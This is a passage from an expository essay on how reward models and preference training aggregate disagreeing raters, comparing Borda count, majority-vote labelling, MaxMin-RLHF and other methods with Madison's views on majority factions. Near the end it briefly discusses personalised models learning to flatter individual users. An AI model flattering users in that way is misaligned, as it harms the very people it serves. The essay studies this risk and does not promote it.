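The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for A, and the right side is A's Borda count. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count than another must also have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, also ranks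 answers by Borda count.

The assumption of unlimited data matters for the question of size because a small pool can produce the wrong order by chance. A larger pool reduces such errors by bringing the scores closer to the Borda order. But if the Borda order itself is bad for a minority, adding raters from the same population only makes that result more certain.

### A small preference against a great need

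Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off, so most feedback favours other content, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while low-income students may never learn how they could pay for college.

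The paper suggests that 80 per cent of the users might have high incomes, but it does not say how much each group cares whether an answer mentions the grant. Suppose a high-income student values an answer without the grant at 1 and an answer with it at 0, while a low-income student values them at 0 and 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But 80 per cent of the students choose the answer without the grant, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. If the grant were worth 1,000 to a low-income student instead of 10, every student would still make the same choice.

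No formula can recover the missing information from these comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example in which two populations choose between answers A and B. Everyone in both populations values A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Both populations split 50 to 50 between the answers, so a method that uses only the choices has to rank the answers the same way for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

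Borda count scores an answer by its position in each person's ranking, so a top-ranked answer adds the same amount whether the person mildly likes it or badly needs it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual cases, these scores still rank answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because the strong feelings all concern one answer and come from one group.

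Ignoring strength of feeling can also protect people. Madison feared majorities driven by passion, and a rule that added up strength of feeling would give the most weight to the people with the most hatred. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It is also hard to compare one person's 10 with another person's 1, and people who knew that the company weighed intensity would have a reason to exaggerate. Counting every rater equally avoids those problems but disadvantages the low-income students.

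Comparisons may still carry some information about how strongly raters care, because people choose less consistently when they care little. Suppose each student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values. A high-income student, for whom the difference between the answers is 1, picks the answer without the grant only 73 per cent of the time, while a low-income student almost always picks the one with the grant. The grant then wins about 42 per cent of comparisons, instead of the 20 per cent it would win if students always picked the answer they preferred. If the high-income students cared half as much, it would win just over half. A company that asked each rater the same question several times and kept their usual answer would remove most of this information, although the change would look like an improvement in quality.

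Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that supports the same conclusion. It compares the average value people get from the winning answer with the average value they could have got from the best one. In the worst case, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. So a pool of careful, consistent raters, which most companies would want, can reveal the least about who needs what.

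Even when raters waver, an answer that is worse on average can win most comparisons. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone values one answer at 0.5. Ninety per cent of people value the other at 1, but the remaining 10 per cent find it offensive and value it at −10. The offensive answer's average value is −0.1, yet it wins about 56 per cent of comparisons if everyone wavers according to the formula.

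### Majority-vote labelling

Companies that pay several people to judge the same comparison often keep only the majority's answer, a practice called majority-vote labelling. Halpern and colleagues say that the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately because they regard dissent as noise. When raters want different things, majority-vote labelling reduces the minority's share of the labels before training starts.

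In the Pell Grant example, 20 per cent of raters want the grant information. If the company draws panels of three at random, the minority has at least two members on only 10.4 per cent of them, so it decides 10.4 per cent of the labels. The table shows the results for different panel sizes. The last two columns give how often the trained chatbot would mention the grant if it was equally likely to mention or omit it before training. They use the ideal formula for the tilt strength, β, which sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

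| Labels | Share favouring the grant | Score gap | Grant mentioned, β = 1 | Grant mentioned, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's choice | 20% | 1.39 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Majority of 3 | 10.4% | 2.15 | 10.4% | 0.16% |
| Majority of 5 | 5.8% | 2.79 | 5.8% | 0.02% |
| Majority of 11 | 1.2% | 4.44 | 1.2% | 0.0002% |

Training reproduces the split in the pool only when every choice is kept and β is 1. The chatbot then mentions the grant as often as raters asked for it. At β = 3, training on the same labels almost eliminates mentions of the grant. Labelling by majority vote has a similar effect to raising β. With 11 raters, it widens the score gap about 3.2 times, so its result at β = 1 is close to that of raw labels at β = 3. If a company does both, the effects compound.

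The chatbot's starting habits matter as well. If it had mentioned the grant nine times in ten before training, raw labels would leave it doing so 69 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 12 per cent at β = 3. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real training doesn't reach the formula's ideal. But adding raters hurts the minority here. Hiring 11 people per comparison instead of three cuts the minority's share of the labels by a factor of nine, even though it sounds like a more careful way to learn what people want.

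As panels grow, the label comes closer to always recording what most of the population prefers. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the Pell Grant case, every label would favour leaving the grant out. Widening the gap between the two answers' scores would then always lower the loss, so the gap would keep growing unless training ended early or included a penalty on large scores.

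### When the rule favours a compromise

Borda count can put an answer first even when a majority prefers another, and this sometimes helps the minority. Suppose that 55 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order X, C, Y, while 45 per cent rank them C, Y, X. X beats each of the others by 55 to 45. C loses to X but beats Y unanimously, so across its two comparisons raters prefer C 72.5 per cent of the time on average, against 55 per cent for X and 22.5 per cent for Y. A reward model trained on every rater's choices would put C first. C is the minority's favourite and the majority's second choice, while X is the minority's last choice.

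Under the Copeland rule X comes first, because it wins both of its contests. Real panels are too small to always produce that result. A panel of three prefers X to C in about 57 per cent of cases, so C still has the highest average. Majority-vote labelling puts X first only when panels have 19 or more members. So here too a minority does better with a small panel than a large one, provided the company discards the dissenting votes.

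Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which Borda count overrides an enthusiastic majority. One answer is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. A second is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to everyone else, and a third is worth 2 to everybody. Most people prefer the first answer, and it has by far the highest average value, but the second has a slightly higher Borda count (0.60 against 0.57). The paper presents this as a failure to find the best answer on average, though the 40 per cent who get nothing from the first answer might not see it as a failure.

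The protection is fragile, however, because it depends on which answers the raters compare. C wins only because the answers include Y, which nobody ranks first. If the company had offered only X and C, X would have won. If X and C are equally common in the comparisons, C wins only when Y makes up more than 10 per cent of the answers. The raters' opinions are the same in every case, and collecting more of them would not make the result depend less on the choice of answers.

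Language models make the problem worse because they tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-copies can change which answer wins, even though it depends on how the model generates text and how the developer filters it as much as on what people want. A developer could unintentionally disadvantage a minority just by using a different model to write the answers.

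Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each political group valued each option, and calculated the Borda order. In 306 questions, about 20 per cent, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the order even if nobody's opinion changed, and in 136 it could change the winner. Half of the 306 needed a change equivalent to shifting less than 23 per cent of the comparisons from some options to others. The study used survey options, not chatbot answers, and its estimates rely on an assumed link between how much people value an option and how often they choose it.

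Compromise also disadvantages people with unusual needs. Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that Borda count rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average value, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. That may be tolerable for summaries, but a middling answer that offends nobody may be nearly useless to someone who needs a firm warning about self-harm.

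### What trained reward models do

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models are trained on only a few judgments of each pair and have to score text that wasn't in their training data. Two studies compared training on majority labels with training on every rater's labels, and neither found that keeping the dissenting labels solved the problem.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted raters' disputes by cause and also trained reward models on the same two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the public version left out the pairs with the most disagreement. The researchers restored them, bringing the total to about 12,000 pairs. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority's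 labels and another on every individual label, then tested both on 500 held-out pairs.

The first measure was how strongly each model favoured the answer it scored higher. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority, the model trained on majority labels gave that answer a 79 per cent chance of winning on average, and the model trained on all labels gave it 67 per cent. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figures were 66 and 58 per cent. Keeping the dissenting labels made the model less confident about nearly all pairs, including those without dissent.

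For a minority, it matters more whether a model is less sure where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by treating a small score gap as a sign that raters had disagreed strongly. On their measure, a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on every label did no better, at 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger reward models from other developers scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

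Another type of reward model, which learns to predict the helpfulness scores directly, showed the same pattern. When it was trained on combined scores, the gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed, 1.34 on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 on ties. Training a chatbot on such scores would push it almost as hard towards one side of a real dispute as towards an answer everyone liked.

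This seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts no gap when raters split evenly and the developer keeps every label. The likely explanation is that the test pairs were new to the models. A reward model that has learned to favor thorough answers, for example, will apply that preference to a new pair as confidently as usual, even if people disagree about that pair. Zhang and colleagues found that models designed to predict a spread of opinion, rather than a single score, were better at identifying pairs that people disagree about.

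AI judges had a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs, it named a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 per cent). In disputes over whether to comply with a request, it chose the answer that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent, so it would usually have ruled against people who thought the chatbot should have refused.

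Muhumuza and colleagues also used their hate-speech posts, each labelled by three raters, to train three versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The first learned from the majority label for each post. The second learned from the proportion of raters who chose each label, so a split of two to one became 67 and 33 per cent. The third learned to predict each of 106 raters' labels separately, and the researchers averaged its predictions.

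On the 1,892 test posts, the model trained on majority labels was right on 80 per cent of the posts where raters had agreed and 58 per cent of those where they had disagreed. Training on label proportions gave nearly the same results, and training to imitate individual raters gave 83 and 55 per cent. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that later training steps cannot recover what majority voting discards, and that the problem has to be fixed when people collect the labels.

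Their accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Measuring accuracy requires one correct label per post, and the natural choice for a disputed post is the majority's. A model could represent the dissenting rater perfectly and still be marked wrong. If two of three raters said "offensive", a different three might have said "hateful", so any model should do worse on these posts. The models also had to name a single label. A model that predicts a 67 to 33 split will name the same label as one trained only on the majority's view, much as a high β turns a modest lead into near certainty.

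The labels had a clearer effect on the models' confidence. When the model trained on majority labels made a mistake on posts that raters had split between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71 per cent. The figure was 65 per cent for the model trained on proportions and 50 per cent for the one that imitated individuals. Lower confidence gives a moderator some reason to check a post, so keeping the dissent had practical value even though it did not change the verdicts. The study covers one dataset and one kind of small model and did not test a reward model, so it is only suggestive about chatbots.

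Raters can also disagree because a company gave them different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this using Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They had GPT‑3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that a reward model could not predict from a request which standard applied. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

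A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, and one trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7 per cent. The model trained on the mixture did so in 25.1 per cent, even though the harmlessness labels were not a small minority. A group whose safety depends on a firm rule gets much less protection from a score that blends the rule with other people's wish for a useful answer.

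### How a score can overrule everyone

When each answer can be scored independently, the Borda order never puts an answer below one that every rater likes less. Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they apply the same calculation to the features of every text instead of setting each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem, first proved by Ge and co-authors, that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

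A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a score can depend only on an answer's length and on whether it cites a source. Raters prefer the longer answer by 60 to 40, whether it is slightly longer or much longer. When two answers are equally long, all raters prefer the one with a source. The company collects three sets of comparisons:

- 1,000 between a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer, neither with a source
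- 1,000 between a 100-word answer without a source and a 500-word answer with one
- 10 between two equally long answers, only one of which has a source

The comparisons between 100 and 200 words suggest that each extra 100 words adds about 0.41 to an answer's lead. At that rate the 500-word answer should lead by 1.62, but its 60 to 40 result corresponds to a lead of only 0.41. Because the score is a simple sum, the model can fit this result only by reducing the value of length or by counting the source against the answer. The best fit does both. It subtracts about 0.74 from the score of any answer with a source, and so predicts that only 32 per cent of raters will prefer the sourced answer, although every rater who was asked preferred it.

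The unanimous comparisons would outweigh the others if there were more than about 35 of them, so in this example the company could fix the problem by collecting more of them. Collecting more of the other comparisons would make it worse. But the theorem shows that the reversal is possible even when the data include every rater's choice between every pair of answers. It covers Bradley-Terry and a wide family of similar methods.

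Halpern and colleagues do not show how often this happens, and they note that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. Their theorem also concerns models that add up fixed features, while the large networks that companies use can adjust their features during training. Other researchers have extended the result to some richer models. The more realistic worry for a small group is a milder version of this effect. If the group's requests are rare in the data, its members may agree completely about what they need and still get scores based mainly on what everyone else preferred on other subjects.

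## Training methods that give smaller groups weight

A developer can give a small group more influence over a single score by changing the rule that combines the ratings, but not by adding raters. Researchers have proposed several rules that could protect a minority whatever its share of the pool. These rules differ in what the developer has to know about the raters and in what the majority gives up.

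### Training for the least satisfied group

In 2024 Chakraborty and co-authors proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which borrows the egalitarian principle that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. The developer divides the raters into groups and fits a separate reward model to each group's choices. The developer then trains the language model to raise its average score on whichever group's reward model scores it lowest, with the usual penalty for changing too much. Group size does not enter the formula, so a group that makes up 2 per cent of the pool counts as much as one that makes up 80 per cent.

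In the Pell Grant example, high-income students valued an answer without the grant at 1 and an answer with it at 0, while low-income students valued them at 0 and 10. If the chatbot mentions the grant in a share p of its answers, high-income students get 1 − p on average and low-income students get 10p. Leaving the penalty aside, the rule maximises the lower of these averages, which happens when they are equal, at p = 1/11. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant about 9 per cent of the time, less than the 20 per cent that standard training produced at β = 1, because the rule stops helping low-income students once their average matches that of high-income students.

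The result also depends on where each group's scale starts. A comparison reveals only the gap between two scores, so a reward model fits the choices equally well if the developer adds the same number to all of its scores. If the low-income students' values were −10 and 0 instead of 0 and 10, they would make the same choices, but they would always be the worst-off group, and the chatbot would mention the grant every time. If the developer puts both groups on a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot mentions it half the time, and the high-income students' average falls to 0.5. The developer cannot tell from the ratings which of these scales is fair.

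The rule ignores a group's share, but the group's reward model still needs data. To test what happens when the minority is small, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) simulated two groups of raters on two tasks in *SharedRep-RLHF*. For writing film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text but also preferred it short. For solving school maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning.

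They also proposed a successor, SharedRep-RLHF, which uses everybody's choices to learn features the groups have in common, such as correctness. It then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. The table gives the minority's average score under both methods.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
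| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the researchers gave the max-min rule the groups' true preferences, the minority scored about 0.81 on reviews and 0.4 on maths. Both methods fell well short of those scores. Sharing features helped most when the minority was tiny. But on maths, MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15 per cent, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own gains little from the majority's. MaxMin's maths scores are also erratic, with a 1 per cent minority scoring higher than a 5 per cent one, so chance probably explains some of the differences.

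The main results include only the minority's scores, so they don't show what the majority lost. The language models were small, and the simulated groups, unlike real raters, followed fixed formulas.

Under these methods, unlike standard training, a larger pool helps a minority. In theory, MaxMin's error in estimating a group's preferences shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of judgments its members have made. A group that supplies 1 per cent of the data has 50 judgments in a dataset of 5,000 and 5,000 in a dataset of 500,000, so the larger dataset would cut the error to about a tenth. MaxMin uses the extra data to build a better reward model for the group, which then counts in full, whereas standard training would use it to measure the majority's lead more precisely.

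### Keeping every rating

A developer who doesn't want to sort raters into groups can at least stop discarding dissenting ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared five ways of handling disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. A model without safety training wrote the answers, all in response to requests about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

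The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using direct preference optimisation. The table shows how much toxicity fell on average with each kind of label.

| Labels used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

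Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Averaging came close even though, like majority voting, it produces one label per answer, so the advantage probably doesn't come only from training on more labels. Majority voting may do worse because it ignores how strongly people feel. If one rater gives an answer 5 for toxicity and two give it 3, the majority's label is 3, but the average is 3.67, which rounds to 4. Training on the full five-point scale also worked better than converting the same ratings to yes or no, which lowered toxicity by 0.198. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less informative because only about 260 answers would have qualified.

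These figures measure overall toxicity, not whether the people who dissented were better served. GPT‑4o-mini did the scoring, and although it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, it applied one standard to everyone. In the same study, models trained on Black participants' ratings scored slightly lower for emotional awareness than models trained on white participants' ratings. But Black participants had judged the original answers to be more emotionally aware than white participants had, so the lower score may only mean that GPT‑4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to white participants' standard.

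### Keeping the spread of scores

A single score does not show the developer which answers people disagree about, even when it is based on every rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to show this disagreement. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another predicts how likely each of several evenly spaced scores is. The developer trains the model so that scores drawn at random from two answers' distributions reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide distribution, without anyone having to record who the raters are.

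They tried the method on the Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the version that predicts an average and a spread, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness judgments alone, 77 per cent after training on the harmlessness judgments alone and 53 per cent after training on both. The model had no information about the two standards, but the drop still shows that something other than the answers was affecting the ratings.

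A developer can then be cautious by training towards the bottom of each range instead of its middle. In the test on jailbreaks, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores did so 32.1 per cent of the time when the researchers used its average, but 13.4 per cent when they used the score at the bottom 1 per cent of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the standard model, so people with harmless requests lost little. However, half of the comparisons came from raters judging harmlessness, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work if only one rater in a hundred objected.

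This kind of caution protects people against harm better than against missing out. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of people value an offensive answer at 1, 10 per cent value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0.5. If the model has learned these values, the lowest value is −10 for the offensive answer and 0.5 for the alternative, so the cautious rule picks the alternative. In the Pell Grant example, the lowest value is 0 for both answers, because high-income students get nothing from the grant and low-income students get nothing without it. The rule then gives no reason to mention the grant.

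### Two answers from one rater

Some information about a minority is missing from the ratings no matter how many people supply them. Suppose a company wants to know whether people prefer blunt or gentle feedback on their writing. In one possible population, nobody cares and everyone picks at random. In another, half the people always want blunt feedback and half always want gentle feedback. If each rater makes one choice, the ratings split about 50 to 50 in both populations, even with a million raters.

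Having each rater make two choices distinguishes the populations, because an indifferent person's choices match half the time, while a person with a firm preference always chooses the same way. Halpern and colleagues report theorems showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people a population contains and how common each is. The developer needs to know only which choices came from the same person, so it could identify each rater by a random number.

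A developer who cares how benefits are shared needs to know how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both are worth 2 on average. A developer who multiplies people's values instead of adding them, a measure called Nash welfare, prefers the equal answer. With one person from each half, the product is 4 for the equal answer and 3 for the unequal one. Collecting one choice per person isn't enough for this developer, because it doesn't reveal whether an even split hides strong opposing preferences.

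Asking raters twice does not disadvantage the majority, though acting on the result might. Many datasets already contain several comparisons from each rater. Raters in Community Alignment made about 65 each on average, but the standard formula ignores which comparisons came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues also mention that asking raters to pick the best of three answers can reveal much more than asking them to compare two, and that how long a rater takes to decide may show how strongly they feel.

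### Spreading answers over a cycle

Raters' preferences can also form cycles like those that Miller studied in politics. Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. A reward model ranks answers by Borda count, so it puts B first, and strong training would make the chatbot give B nearly every time, even though 65 per cent of raters prefer A to B.

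Nash learning from human feedback does not use the scores. Developers train the language model in a game against versions of itself, where the answer raters would be more likely to prefer wins. The ideal result is a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. In this example the chatbot would give A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent, so every group sometimes gets its favourite. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters choose very reliably, the most value people could lose on average is at most about half as much as under standard training. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller loss.

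Game-based training doesn't require the developer to know anything about the raters, but it protects smaller groups only where majority preferences form a cycle. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the ideal mix contains only that answer. The chatbot would then never mention the Pell Grant, unless the penalty for changing too much during training preserved some mentions. Game-based training therefore helps groups that win some contests and lose others, but not a permanent minority.

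### Which answers can be local

The methods described so far all produce one model for everybody, so an outvoted group has no equivalent of a state legislature. Developers can provide something similar by training separate reward models for different groups, or even for each person, and using the one that fits the user to guide the chatbot's responses.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a way to build personal reward models from a few components shared by everyone. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these components, so adding someone new means estimating only their weights. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them.

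Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making the majority worse off, and points to a benchmark on which personalised models did 15 to 30 per cent better than other models. The main drawback is the extra computing and storage, though one existing system can serve thousands of small personal add-ons from a single processor.

She also proposes limits on personalisation. Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise can vary freely, because they mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that harms third parties should be the same for everyone. For value-laden topics, emotional conversations and vulnerable users, she would allow personalisation only with safeguards such as openness and user control.

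This division has one advantage over Madison's, because a personal model has no minority to outvote, while a state can oppress its own minorities, as the southern states did. A model for a whole group can still outvote some of its members, because they disagree too. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants and found values from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings would therefore still override many women.

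Personalisation would settle many of the disputes described so far. People who like short answers could have them, and speakers of African American Language could get replies in their own variety. It would help less with the Pell Grant, because a student who has never heard of the grant may not know to ask for it. It could also make flattery worse. A model that learns from one person's clicks can learn precisely how to flatter them, and the user who enjoys the flattery may be the one it harms most. Gârbacea recognises this danger and warns that a system could also steer people's preferences towards commercially or politically useful ends.

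Personal models cannot settle the most serious disputes. When a user asks for abuse aimed at an ethnic group, the model follows the user's preferences, but the abuse harms other people. Such requests therefore need one rule for everyone, and somebody has to decide what it says. Madison wanted a national veto over state laws for a similar reason. Leaving matters of taste to personal models reduces the number of shared rules, but those that remain cover the matters on which a hostile majority could do the most damage.

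For decisions that apply to everyone, Freedman suggests a jury of personal reward models. The language model writes several different answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. She mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular answer, because near-copies of an answer do not change the result. The developer could give small groups extra seats, and outsiders could inspect both the jury and the rule. In a test with simulated people holding the values of different centuries, the choice of jurors and of voting rule substantially changed the outcome. But the jury decides by vote, so a group that remains a minority on it can still lose.

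### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with this by considering who agrees as well as how many. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Publishing the most popular notes would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints. It then predicts each rating from the overall average, how generous the rater is, how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant, and the note's own helpfulness. The note appears only if its own helpfulness is high enough. If only one camp likes a note, the formula attributes most of that approval to slant.

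A developer could score a chatbot's answers in a similar way. Suppose 80 per cent of raters belong to one camp and 20 per cent to another. Answer X pleases 90 per cent of the larger camp and 10 per cent of the smaller, so 74 per cent of all raters like it. Answer Y pleases 65 per cent of each camp. X would win an ordinary vote count, but a rule that rewards agreement across camps would favour Y. Choosing Y over X lowers the larger camp's approval by 25 percentage points and raises the smaller camp's by 55. Raters do not have to say which camp they belong to, though the developer needs enough ratings from each person to work it out.

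The rule protects people on either side of the main divide, but not a small group that both sides dislike or ignore. American parties competed for western votes in the 1880s, so requiring them to agree would probably not have stopped the Chinese Exclusion Act. Flattery would also pass the test if both camps enjoy it. X can leave a post without a note when none passes, but a chatbot usually has to say something even if no answer satisfies both camps.

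### Who counts as a group

MaxMin-RLHF requires someone to decide which groups exist. A developer who sorts raters by gender can miss a more important division between religious groups. Finer categories do not solve the problem, because the groups soon become tiny. Two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three political leanings make 120 combinations, so a pool the size of Community Alignment's would have about 30 people in each on average.

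Chakraborty and co-authors also offered a way to sort raters automatically by their choices. This can group people who share a taste, such as a preference for short answers, but not a background. Someone still has to choose how many groups to look for, and the method may merge a small group into a larger one.

The max-min rule has no natural minimum group size. If every person is a group, the least satisfied individual sets the target. Even when groups are much larger than that, the developer may have trouble telling which is worst off. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the number of judgments enough to guarantee identifying the worst-off group grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next one, so halving the gap multiplies the number by about 16.

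Training methods that give minorities more weight also help minorities with harmful preferences. Max-min training drops the majority vote that Madison relied on to defeat minority factions. If 2 per cent of raters want racial abuse and are the least satisfied group, max-min training pushes the chatbot towards what they want. Training towards the bottom of the range of scores instead gives power to people who object, which blocks the abuse. But it would also let a few raters who find any friendly mention of gay people offensive make the chatbot avoid the subject.

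The obvious remedy is to exclude preferences that harm others before combining the rest, but someone has to judge which preferences those are. If a company does, it holds something like the power independent of the majority that Madison considered an unreliable protection for minorities. Gârbacea wants to set these limits through an open process in which people can contest the results, but those people may themselves be a majority.

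The methods also differ in how much they threaten raters' privacy. Distributional preference learning and game-based training need no information about raters, and collecting two comparisons per person requires only a way to link them. MaxMin-RLHF requires known or inferred group membership, which can mean recording race, religion or sexual orientation. Inferring membership from ratings avoids asking raters about it but can still expose them, since Gârbacea notes that seemingly harmless preferences can reveal political views, health conditions and sexual orientation. A personal model stores such clues for every user. People who face hostility have good reason not to disclose who they are, and a rule based on declared groups cannot count those who don't.

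## Coordination among users and why pooled feedback needs none

Madison thought that members of a majority with a shared unjust motive still had to find one another and act together to get their way, and he expected a large country to make this hard. If the same difficulty held back a majority of raters, a developer would have less need for special training methods to protect the minority.

### Roads, newspapers and hashtags

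In *The Federalist Papers No. 14*, published later in the same month as *The Federalist 10*, Madison predicted that better roads and new canals would make it easier for people across the Union to deal with one another. He presented this as good news because he was answering critics who thought the country too large for representatives to govern. He did not mention that the roads would also help debtors in different states write to one another.

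Madison came closer to the problem in *Public Opinion*, an essay printed in the *National Gazette* in December 1791. He wrote that whatever helps people exchange opinions, such as good roads, domestic trade, a free press and the circulation of newspapers, is "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits". He called this favourable to liberty where the territory may be too large, a danger he had already raised with Jefferson. But the same reasoning implies that better communication makes a country of the right size too small, and brings unjust majorities together along with just ones. Madison did not draw that conclusion in the essay. By 1791 he was helping to lead an opposition party, which needed newspapers to reach its supporters.

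Online platforms reduce the effect of distance much further. Strangers can find each other through a hashtag and get a rough idea from the number of posts of how many people agree. Distrust also deters them less, because someone posting under an invented name risks little if an ally proves unreliable. Distance therefore gives minorities little protection against petitions, boycotts and other campaigns organised online. Unlike pooled training, though, these campaigns still need someone to organise them.

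### A majority whose members never meet

The following argument is this reference's own.

1. A majority with an unjust aim can harm others only once its members' separate wishes become a single decision.
2. In a republic, the members or their leaders have to bring this about. Someone must propose a measure, supporters must learn that there are enough of them, and their representatives must vote for it together.
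3. In AI training, the company brings it about. It chooses which answers to compare, collects each person's judgment and adds up the results.
4. The total depends on how many judgments favour each answer. It does not depend on whether the people who made them knew about one another.
5. A majority of raters therefore gets its way without concert, so the difficulty of concert does not protect the people it harms.

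The fourth premise follows from the Bradley-Terry loss, which adds one term for each comparison, in any order. Suppose 6,000 out of 10,000 raters prefer an answer that mocks immigrants. The reward model will score that answer 0.41 higher than the alternative whether the 6,000 planned their votes in a group chat or live in 6,000 different villages and each believes that nobody else shares the preference. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, the company combines raters' data anonymously, so the reward model cannot distinguish these cases. Users who only meant to thank a chatbot for a funny reply may not realise that they have voted.

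The company also combines judgments about different things. Debtors in two states who want different bills must settle on one before they can pass it. A reward model has to apply what it learns to new answers, new requests and a wider population, as Halpern and colleagues explain. If one rater rewards a joke about an accent and another rewards a joke about a surname, the model may learn a general preference for jokes about foreigners, even if the two raters never agreed on a proposal or judged the same item.

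The second premise is the easiest to attack, because an election also adds up the choices of people who never meet. Colorado's voters did not have to know one another to cancel protections for gay people in 1992. But the amendment's sponsors had to draft it, collect signatures and campaign for it, so a few people did the coordinating for many. In training, the company does the coordinating for whatever preference is common, usually without sharing it and sometimes without noticing it. The company can also decline to count judgments it considers harmful, which nobody running a fair election can do.

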